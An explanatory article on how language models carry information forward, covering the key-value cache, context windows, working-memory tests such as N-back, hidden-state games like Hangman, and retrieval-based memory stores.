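# Memory and self-monitoring in language models: what persistence and introspection would require

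## How a language model carries information forward

Memory in a language model is the set of ways that earlier text, or the computation done on it, affects what the model produces later. Self-monitoring is the model's use or report of information about its own internal states. The two are related because a report about an earlier state requires some surviving trace of that state. Psychologists divide human and animal memory into several systems, including working, episodic and long-term memory. A language model has a limited window of text, external stores that software can search, and a large set of numbers fixed by training. Researchers ask how closely these match animal memory, what a model would need to carry anything from one conversation to the next, and whether its statements about itself depend on its internal states at all. The answers depend on how the transformer, the network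 design behind most current language models, works.

### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The vocabulary of possible tokens is finite. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model and a standard example, has 50,257. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. In ordinary use they don't change between tokens or between users.

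Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). This first vector is the token's embedding. The network then applies a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It reads the vector and adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes each layer as two additions, with x for the residual stream:

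x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A model passes information from layer to layer while computing a single token, in a fixed number of steps and without randomness. It also passes information from token to token, over an open-ended number of steps that usually each include a random draw. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely conflate the two processes. People often do the same when they talk loosely about a model's "memory".

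### Attention and the key-value cache

Attention is the only operation through which the vector at one position affects the vector at another. Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, describe it in three parts. In every layer, three weight matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label, and the value is the content that the position contributes. For position t, the layer compares the query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every position i up to and including t, and takes a weighted average of the values:

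oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Both sums run over positions 1 to t, and d is the width of the query and key vectors. If two positions have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. For all positions at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where the mask M sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, making its weight zero. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix combines the heads' results before the layer adds them to the residual stream.

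To produce token 1,001, the model needs the keys and values of the thousand tokens before it. Recomputing them at every step would waste computation, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, which has an entry for every earlier token at every layer. The model fills the cache for all prompt tokens in parallel while it processes the prompt. After that, each new token adds one entry per layer.

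The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that the model can read when it produces the next token. GPT-2 small's window holds 1,024 tokens. In Pakniyat's formal description, when a text outgrows the window, the software keeps the most recent tokens and drops the rest. A model may not make good use of the text that does fit. Software also appends results from outside tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, to the context as tokens.

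### A grid of three layers and three positions

The table lists the vectors each layer uses to compute its output at each position, for a model with three layers and a text of three tokens. Here h(2,1) is the residual stream after layer 2 at position 1, and h(0,1) is the embedding of the first token.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | h(2,1) | h(2,1), h(2,2) | h(2,1), h(2,2), h(2,3) |
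| Layer 2 | h(1,1) | h(1,1), h(1,2) | h(1,1), h(1,2), h(1,3) |
| Layer 1 | h(0,1) | h(0,1), h(0,2) | h(0,1), h(0,2), h(0,3) |
| Embedding | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |

The vector h(3,1), the final output at position 1, appears in no cell. Layer 3 at position 2 uses a key and a value that come from h(2,1), the vector that entered layer 3 at position 1, and there is no fourth layer to make keys and values out of h(3,1). Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, give the general rule: each cache entry belongs to one position and one layer, comes from the vector entering that layer, and never changes once written. (The looped transformers of their title run the same block of layers several times before each token, which lengthens the columns of the grid.)

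So h(3,1) can affect later columns only through the choice of token 2. The output head turns h(3,1) into probabilities, the software draws token 2, and the embedding of token 2 starts the next column as h(0,2). Little of the information in h(3,1) can pass this way, because it has 768 numbers and one choice among 50,257 tokens carries less than 16 bits. If token 2 was already part of the prompt, the software doesn't use the output head at position 1, and h(3,1) affects nothing that follows.

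Inside the network, information also cannot move down the grid to an earlier layer, and each step to a later position uses up a layer. A result that first appears in h(1,1) can enter position 3 through layer 2's attention, so that layer's MLP and all of layer 3 can still process it. If the result first appears in h(2,1), it can enter position 3 only through layer 3's attention, and only that layer's MLP can process it before the output head scores the next token. The model can return a result from a late layer to the bottom of the stack only by writing it out as a token.

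Suppose a model has to report at position 3 on its own state at position 1. The report could depend on the earlier computation as well as the text, because position 3 has access to keys and values from h(0,1), h(1,1) and h(2,1). In a model with dozens of layers, position 3 lacks direct access only to what the last layer added at position 1.

Later positions cannot access everything the model computed earlier. The probabilities of the tokens it did not choose are computed only after the final layer, so a later report can draw on them only to the extent that lower layers already held much the same information. The cache also does not store queries or attention weights, so information about which words an earlier position drew on, and how strongly, survives only through its effect on the keys and values of higher layers. Because cached entries never change, they cannot adapt to a question that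 comes later. Later positions must either find what the answer needs in those entries or work it out themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the cache entries hold information about how the computation is going. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the cached values over layers to get one vector per token, measured how far and at what angle this vector moved from each token to the next, and used the result to predict whether the model's answer was right. On an accuracy scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, their score for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached about 64 on competition mathematics and 75 on questions that require theorems. The probability of the model's top token, a common measure of confidence, reached 59 and 45. Their figures for a second model, Qwen2-7B, are higher but hard to interpret, because the same confidence measure scored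 12 and 5 there, so far below chance that reversing it would beat the cache score. An outside program did the measuring in both cases, and the experiment did not test whether the model itself uses these signals when it describes its own state.

### Rebuilding the cache

In a standard transformer, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache, so the cache is not a memory in its own right, even though it builds up over a conversation and vanishes if the software deletes it. Pakniyat proves the key step, that appending a token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged. The proof works through the layers in order. The embeddings of the earlier tokens do not depend on the new one. If the vectors entering a layer at the earlier positions are unchanged, so are their queries, keys and values. The mask gives the new token zero weight at those positions, and every other operation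 works on one position at a time, so the vectors leaving the layer there are also unchanged.

Anyone with the same tokens and weights can recompute the cache from scratch. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the text records the result of every draw. Recomputation does require all the text behind the cache, so this argument doesn't apply to a cache kept after its source text is gone.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested whether six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, produce the same text without their cache of keys and values. Each model generated 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step, always choosing the most probable token. All six produced identical tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. The team also tried a shortcut, rebuilding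 the keys and values from saved residual vectors. It worked for layers that attend to the whole text but failed on Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and need extra tracking of positions.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to contradict this. They compared cached and uncached generation on school mathematics problems with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and in 16-bit arithmetic the wording diverged in every run. They attribute this to rounding. When a computer keeps only a few significant digits, the order of addition can change the sum. In the 16-bit format that many models use, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Cached and uncached runs add the same numbers in different orders. When they switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the wording no longer diverged.

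Differences in output length probably explain much of the conflict. Qasim and colleagues stopped after 30 tokens, whereas Chodavarapu and Xu ran to 128, and a tiny numerical difference doesn't change the text until two candidate tokens are almost tied. Lorup (2026) measured how long this takes in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*. For each of 200 science questions, he built two caches from identical tokens in a model with 14 billion parameters, one by processing the text token by token, as in live generation, and the other in a single pass. At 16-bit precision, the caches differed by a median of 1.2%. The next token was the same in all 200 cases, but the wording later diverged in 166, typically after 88 tokens.

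The divergence changed individual answers without making the model better or worse overall. In Lorup's test, 49 final answers differed, but the totals were 93 correct with one cache and 95 with the other. At 32 bits, no wording differed. The order of operations was enough to explain the divergence. When Lorup rebuilt the cache token by token in 12 further cases, it matched the original live cache bit for bit every time, even at 16 bits. He then swapped whole caches between paired runs that had diverged. The continuations followed the caches they received in all 24 pairs, and in all 43 pairs at a later stage of the model's training.

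Deleting the cache therefore loses no information as long as the text remains. It can change the exact wording of the text the model generates next, unless the software repeats the arithmetic in the same order or uses higher precision. If the model reports on its earlier states after a deletion, the traces it can draw on are copies that the network made by processing the text again.

The size of the cache shows why software bothers to keep it. The model description in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the version with 8 billion parameters 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives a width of 128 per head. The configuration of the Llama 3.1 version, which *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces, confirms that width and lists 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each)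 and a maximum of 131,072 positions, in line with the 128K context length in Meta's own announcement. Counting one key and one value, each token costs

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

A full window of 131,072 tokens then needs 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights themselves at 2 bytes each. The text of the whole window fits in 384 KiB, because the vocabulary has 128,256 entries and 3 bytes are enough to identify a token. In each layer, later positions have access to only 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers for each earlier token, computed from a vector of 4,096.

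Other designs store far less. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* puts Qwen3 8B at 144 KiB a token and DeepSeek V3, a much larger model that compresses its keys and values, at 68.6 KiB. The part of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text takes up about 3.1 KiB a token. Some recent models also include layers that keep a fixed-size state, which the network updates with each token, instead of a separate entry for each token.

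### From session to session

The network by itself carries nothing from one conversation to the next except its weights. Pakniyat shows that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current context and the weights. Two new sessions with the same opening text therefore start from the same state, whatever either user said the day before. A model that always takes the most probable token must also fall into a loop if it runs for long enough, because the number of possible contexts is finite and the same context always leads to the same continuation.

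Serving software may keep a cache between the turns of a conversation. Xing and colleagues mention that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, does this so that the model doesn't have to reread the conversation at each turn. The cache is computed from the text, so it saves time but contains nothing the model couldn't work out from the transcript. A past conversation can affect a new one only through a step outside the network's ordinary operation: software puts old text back into the context or restores a saved internal state, or someone changes the weights.

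Four terms from psychology are useful for comparing these mechanisms with animal memory. Working memory is the small amount of information that a mind keeps active, updates and uses during a task, such as the digits of a sum in mental arithmetic. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including when and where they happened and the rememberer's part in them. Semantic memory is general knowledge without memory of learning it, such as the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Procedural memory is skill that people show by doing something, such as riding a bicycle, and often cannot put into words.

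## Working memory and the context window

Working memory involves both holding information and letting it go. Someone who multiplies 23 by 7 in their head has to hold 140 while computing 21, add the two, and then let go of both. Much of the later research builds on Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model, which has separate stores for speech sounds and images, and a central executive that directs attention between them.

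George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven meaningful units in working memory. A unit can be a familiar group of smaller items, such as a well-known abbreviation. Nelson Cowan later reviewed a large body of data and lowered the estimate to about four, within a range of three to five (Kutomanov, *Instruction Capacity*, 2026).

A language model's counterpart to working memory would have to keep information active, update it as a task progresses, remove outdated items, and select what to hold and use according to the task. Psychologists call this selection executive control. Three parts of the model are plausible candidates: the context window, the residual stream at the position the model is currently processing, and a small set of representations within that stream that the model can put into words.

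### The context window as a store

A context window of 131,072 tokens can hold a full-length novel. Every token stays unchanged until the software drops it, so the window is more like a page someone keeps in view than the few items a person can hold in mind. The network cannot remove individual items from the window. If a user gives a date and then corrects it, both dates stay in the text, and the keys and values for the wrong date stay in the cache.

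Models often fail to use text that is in the window. Kutomanov reviews several tests of this. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the needed item was at the very beginning or end of the input and noticeably lower when it was in the middle. Of the 17 models tested on RULER, all with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. Another test, NoLiMa, removed the words that a question shared with the passage answering it, so a model could find the passage only by its meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short inputs. The models in these tests predate 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

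Models also lose track of instructions during long conversations. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test with conversations of 50 turns, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% when models had one standing constraint to follow, and by more than 38% when they had several. In an earlier test, the share of requirements that models met rose by 22 points when the software repeated every requirement at the end of the input, although the repetition added no information. An instruction can therefore be in the context window without much affecting the next token, whereas working memory, as psychologists define it, includes only information that is ready for use.

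Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and a meaningless text to apply them to. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That is far more than the human limit of four, but the rules stayed in the context window throughout, and a person reading from a written list isn't limited to four rules either.

### The N-back task

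Psychologists often test working memory with the N-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In the sequence R, T, K, R with N = 2, people must compare the last R with T, so the right answer is "no match". The first R is a lure because it matches the current letter but is at the wrong distance. People do worse as N grows, and they make most of their false alarms when a lure is present.

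Researchers usually score the task with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which corrects for a tendency to favor one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches answered "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches answered "match". The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2. Answering "match" at the same rate on both kinds of trial gives a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

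In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) ran the task on 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The models have 70 million to 14 billion parameters and date from 2019 to 2024, so they are small and old by 2026 standards. Each prompt contained three solved examples and the correct answers for all letters before the current one. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6, which is about what 60% hits and 40% false alarms would give. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one step away from the target position, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

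A low n-back score could also mean that a model is doing the wrong task. Gong and two co-authors had earlier concluded from GPT-3.5's scores that its working memory held about three items. Hu and Lewis (2024) challenged that interpretation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* To see which letter a model had retrieved, they asked it to name the earlier letter as well as judge whether it matched the current one. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B, a weak model, almost always named the letter one back. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-level model, began correctly but drifted into the 1-back task as its errors accumulated in the text.

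The best model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. At 10-back it was right 57% of the time, or 72% after seeing worked examples of every easier version. These figures are more informative than its accuracy on the match judgment, because only 8 of the 24 letters in a sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would have scored 67%.

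Gong checked for the same misunderstanding. The rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or higher. Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the published failures but little of the decline in his data.

Since every letter stays in the window, the decline must come from how the model finds a letter or how it uses it. If attention spreads over adjacent positions, the model may read the wrong letter. Alternatively, attention may select the right letter while the content of other letters interferes with the decision. Gong calls these the precision and interference accounts, and distinguished them by examining the models' internals on the trials they got wrong.

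He first identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When the model missed a true match, these heads gave an adjacent line more attention than the target's line on only 16%, 7% and 8% of trials at N = 2, 3 and 4. When the model gave a false alarm on a lure, they did so on more than 90% of trials. The heads apparently attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, including at the lure, and the model then has to work out that the lure is at the wrong distance.

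The models did compute that distance. Gong trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to tell matches from lures. At N = 2, the models favored "match" more strongly for a random match than for a random lure 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probe's median score at its best layer rounded to 100%. It also recognized 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could have used it.

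Gong tested for causal effects by changing the activations. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05 at most. He then found the directions in the residual stream that encode each letter's identity and removed half of the component along them from every earlier letter except the target. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60. The false alarm rate fell from 20–30% to about 10%, while the hit rate barely changed. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

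A simplified version of his equation for the intervention shows why it helps:

d′(α) = (s + (1 − α)b) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

Here s is the signal from the true comparison, b is the shift caused by distractors (negative when lures favor "match"), D is the variance that distractors add to the decision, Z is other noise, and α is the fraction of distractor content removed. With s = 2, b = −0.6 and both variances at 1, d′ is 0.99 without the intervention and 1.52 at α = 0.5. The equation also predicts that complete removal works best, but in the experiment it raised d′ by only 0.46, a smaller gain than half-strength removal produced, and Gong has no explanation for this.

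Some of the gain may also come from the intervention marking out the target for the model, since it spares only the target's letter. Gong treats the intervention as a test of causes because anyone applying it has to know the target in advance. His case for interference is strongest on the missed matches, where the model attended to the right place but still answered incorrectly.

The transformer design doesn't make this decline inevitable. Gong trained small transformers on N-back alone, and with two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes, they reached a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. Large models have enough layers to solve the task, but training on ordinary text didn't lead them to solve it this way. The human limit of about four items and a language model's decline on N-back may therefore have different causes, even if they look alike on a graph. However,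 some psychologists also attribute the human limit to interference between items.

### Outdated values

Removing old items is a separate part of working memory, and psychologists test it through proactive interference, in which earlier learning interferes with the recall of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted this test for language models. A model reads a mixed stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform", with each key updated between 3 and 400 times. It then has to give the latest value of every key.

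Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it by about as many points as going from 100 to 200. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values the same key had held shortly before its final one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and with more still, many were values that had never appeared. At 400 updates, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the next size group had fallen to zero.

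Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), but the length of the context window did not (p = 0.886). Together, the two explained only 26% of the variation between models. The regression excluded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because they took too long to run. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The finding that a longer window does not bring better updating may well hold for later models, even if their scores differ.

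Adding updates also lengthens the text, which might lower accuracy by itself. To rule this out, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect when it had to report two keys and below 5% when it had to report all 46. So a model can fail badly even when its input gets no longer. But the number of outdated values per key was the same in both conditions, so the drop reflects the difficulty of reporting many values at once more than interference from old ones. The order of updates also mattered. When all the updates to one key came together instead of mixed with the others, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

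People respond differently to a growing number of outdated values. Their recall gets worse at first and then levels off. Wang and Sun cite Oberauer and Vockenberg, who attribute the plateau to unbinding, in which people actively break the link between a cue and its old value before they store the new one. A transformer has no operation that does this to the cache and can only learn to give the old entries less weight when it reads them. People also benefit from being told to forget or ignore earlier updates, but such instructions helped the models only marginally.

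Wang and Sun conclude that limited resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Gong's two-layer networks are evidence against this, at least for small loads, because they had no trouble with competing letters after training on the task. We can't infer from results at N = 6 what would happen with 400 updates, but a weakness that every trained model shares could come from what the models learned as well as from their design.

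Similar facts also interfere with one another when none of them is out of date. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts of the form "The person is in the location" and then asked about true pairs and recombined ones. As the number of facts per item rose to 20, the models still recognized nearly all the true pairs but accepted more false ones. The true facts were still accessible, which fits Gong's finding that models have trouble using items rather than finding them.

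### What is active during a single token

The residual stream at the current position comes closer to the active part of working memory, because it contains whatever the model is using to choose the next token. But it lasts for only one pass through the layers.

A model can still carry out several steps in one pass. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. If it identifies the spider only in a late layer, few layers remain for recalling the number. Hu and Lewis cite Biran and colleagues, who found that early layers often complete the first step of such questions while later layers fail at the second.

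Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the residual stream that a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer's output, at the same position and at all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

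J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and passing the result through the output head gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later, in an average context. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream, and the team calls combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

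Only about 25 word directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream. They carry meaningful content only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. The readouts are noisy before that band and mostly show the next token after it.

Changing these directions changes what the model does. In the question about legs, "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. The rest of the residual stream matters less for these answers. The team built fuller representations of the intermediate concepts and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping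 the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, although the remainder was much larger.

What enters the J-space depends on the task, which is the best evidence in these studies for something like executive control. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages whose lines were all about the same width. When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke its own lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when it had to state the width or give the first letter of the number. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed the stated width from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but did not change where the model broke its lines.

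The model could also keep a topic in the J-space while writing about something else. The team told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout over a range of layers. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a topic made it appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. People show the same effect when they try not to think of a white bear.

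Whether the model maintains the topic from one token to the next is less clear, because the instruction stays in the context window and attention can fetch the topic again at every position. In another trial, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At one token in the middle of the copying, the readout moved from "arithmetic" in early layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. It looks more like the model recalculated the answer at that token than kept a finished one. Blocking attention to the instruction after the first few copied words would help show whether the model keeps this information or rebuilds it from the instruction at each token.

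The 25 active directions can't be compared with Cowan's four items, because one idea can occupy many directions. After the model reads the single word "shark", for example, the readout also contains "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete.

They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. The model still classified text and extracted answers from a passage about as well as before, but it did much worse on questions that needed several steps of unwritten reasoning. Its performance on school mathematics dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written steps can therefore do part of what the J-space does, and they stay available to every later token.

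### Holding a hidden number

A person who says "I'm thinking of a number between 1 and 10" normally has a number in mind before anyone asks about it. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of a language model. They told the model to think of a number without revealing it, then added a reply in the model's name saying it had done so. Next they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with one question per run and 200 runs per candidate. If the model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the rates of "yes" for all the candidates must sum to 1.

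For most of the 17 models, the sum was close to 0 because they answered "no" to nearly everything. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely reply in a conversation like this. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the required total, with a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 for a range of 1 to 20.

A sum of 1 is necessary for having held a number, but not sufficient. A model that says "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else would get exactly 1 even if it chose nothing when asked to think of a number. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same in every run, so the cache was also the same apart from rounding. If a number had already been settled in the cache, its "yes" rate would have been near 100% and the others near 0. GPT-4o therefore had at most a preference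 for 7 when the question arrived.

Hidden reasoning text changes only some of Huang and colleagues' results. In a second test, the model had to think of four numbers and follow a card-trick routine of repeating, moving and discarding them. The routine ensures that the last remaining number equals one set aside earlier. The model passed if its final reply gave the same value for both. The table shows how some of the models did on each test.

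| Model | Writes reasoning before answering | Sum of "yes" rates, range 1 to 10 | Passed the number routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 1.085 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0 | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 1.195 | 26% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.205 | 96.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.005 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.64 | 100% |

Reasoning helps with the routine because the model can wait until after the last message to invent four numbers, write them down, apply each step and report the result. In the guessing game, the acknowledgement is a fixed sentence and no reasoning text records a choice, so the model has nothing to look up when the question comes. Passing the routine shows that a model can track numbers it has written, which Huang and colleagues don't count as holding a hidden state.

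Their third test is weaker evidence. A model silently chose an object and answered up to 250 comparisons, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still avoided contradicting itself in only 27.5% of games, so most of the contradictions must have had another cause.

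Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot keep a secret consistently. Suppose the letters revealed so far in a game of Hangman fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. If the secret is "cat", the model must reveal the T, and if it is "car", the model must say no. The conversation is the same either way, so the model gives each reply with the same probability in both cases and cannot be right every time. The cache doesn't help, because it is computed only from the same text and weights.

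The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word while the conversation stayed the same, so it does not cover a model that always picks "cat" after a given opening. Such a model could play a consistent game without private memory, because its weights and the text together determine the word. The proof therefore rules out a free choice that leaves no trace in the text, a narrower result than the general impossibility Baldelli and colleagues claim.

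Consistent answers alone can't show whether a model held a number. Stronger evidence would be an internal state that forms before the first question, predicts the answers to all later questions, and changes all of them together when an experimenter alters it. Gurnee and colleagues ran part of this test by telling a model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model name rugby. They made the swap at every position, so the result shows what determined the answer but not when the model chose it. Swapping only in the acknowledgement and then asking several questions would test whether an earlier choice carried over.

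Software can store a secret for the model. Baldelli and colleagues tested models on Hangman and a medical game in which the model acts as a patient with a hidden illness. At a chosen point they copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted everything said so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected all the alternatives. Models given only the public conversation failed regardless of size. So did four memory systems that retrieve facts from earlier in the conversation, where the secret had never appeared. They also documented failures at Hangman in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose standard chat interfaces discarded the reasoning text after each turn.

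Keeping all the reasoning text solves the problem in principle, but the text quickly becomes long and takes a lot of compute to process. Baldelli and colleagues instead gave the model a short private note, which it could update and which the software put back into the prompt at every turn. This restored consistent play, with the secret now stored as ordinary text in the context window and hidden only from the player.

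## Episodic memory and retrieval

The private note that kept the Hangman games consistent was short enough for the software to put back into the prompt at every turn. A record of months of conversation is too long for that, so the software has to select the parts that matter now. People do something similar when they use what psychologists call episodic memory to recall one afternoon out of thousands.

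Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. An episodic memory is about one particular event at a particular time and place, such as getting soaked on a quay in Lisbon last May. Tulving later added the rememberer's sense of having been there to the definition.

### How the brain stores and recalls an event

An event happens only once, so the brain has to store it after a single exposure. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, stores events this way, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually learns what many events have in common.

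Similar events are a problem for fast storage. If yesterday's and today's parking spaces activated the same cells, the two memories would blur together. Pattern separation prevents this by giving similar events different patterns of activity. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) describe a study of birds that hide food. The birds' hippocampus had a distinct pattern for each of more than 100 caches, even when several were at the same location.

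Recall usually starts from a fragment, such as a smell or a name. The fragment reactivates the whole hippocampal pattern for the event, which is called pattern completion. That pattern then reactivates areas of the neocortex that were active during the event, a process called reinstatement. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that reinstatement depends on the hippocampus and that recall depends on reinstatement.

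A study of rats shows that the hippocampus helps restore the link between a fear and the setting where it was learned. After the rats learned to expect a shock in one setting, they froze only there the next day, but a week later they also froze in a different setting. Briefly returning them to the original setting made the fear specific again, except in rats with hippocampal damage.

People often remember the gist of an event and fill in the details from general knowledge. After studying a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", many people remember the word "sleep", which was not on it. Cao and colleagues gave lists like this to language models. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the related words that were missing from the lists, compared with 5.3% of other new words, while two smaller models rejected every one. All three recognized every word they had studied. The lists were still in the context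 window, so the models didn't have to reconstruct anything.

### Retrieval step by step

Developers often describe a searchable store of text as a model's long-term memory. Shan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models*, do this, and give the example of a customer-service system that recalls a past refund request as episodic memory. The usual procedure has six steps:

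1. Software splits the record into passages, often a few sentences or paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model, usually a separate network, turns each passage into one vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software stores each vector with its passage.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too.
5. The software compares this query vector with every stored vector and keeps the k best matches.
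6. It inserts the text of those k passages into the context window, and the language model reads them like any other text.

The comparison in step 5 is normally the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, n) = q·n / (|q| |n|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Where does the user live?" has the vector (1, 0), and the store contains three notes.

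| Note | Date | Vector | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Leeds. | March | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| The user rents a flat in York. | June | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| The user's bicycle needs a new tire. | July | (0, 1) | 0 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. With k = 1, the software inserts the Leeds note and the model gives an outdated answer. The York note corrects the Leeds note, but the cosine measures only similarity, not which note came later. With k = 2, the model receives both notes but can't determine which is current unless the text includes the dates.

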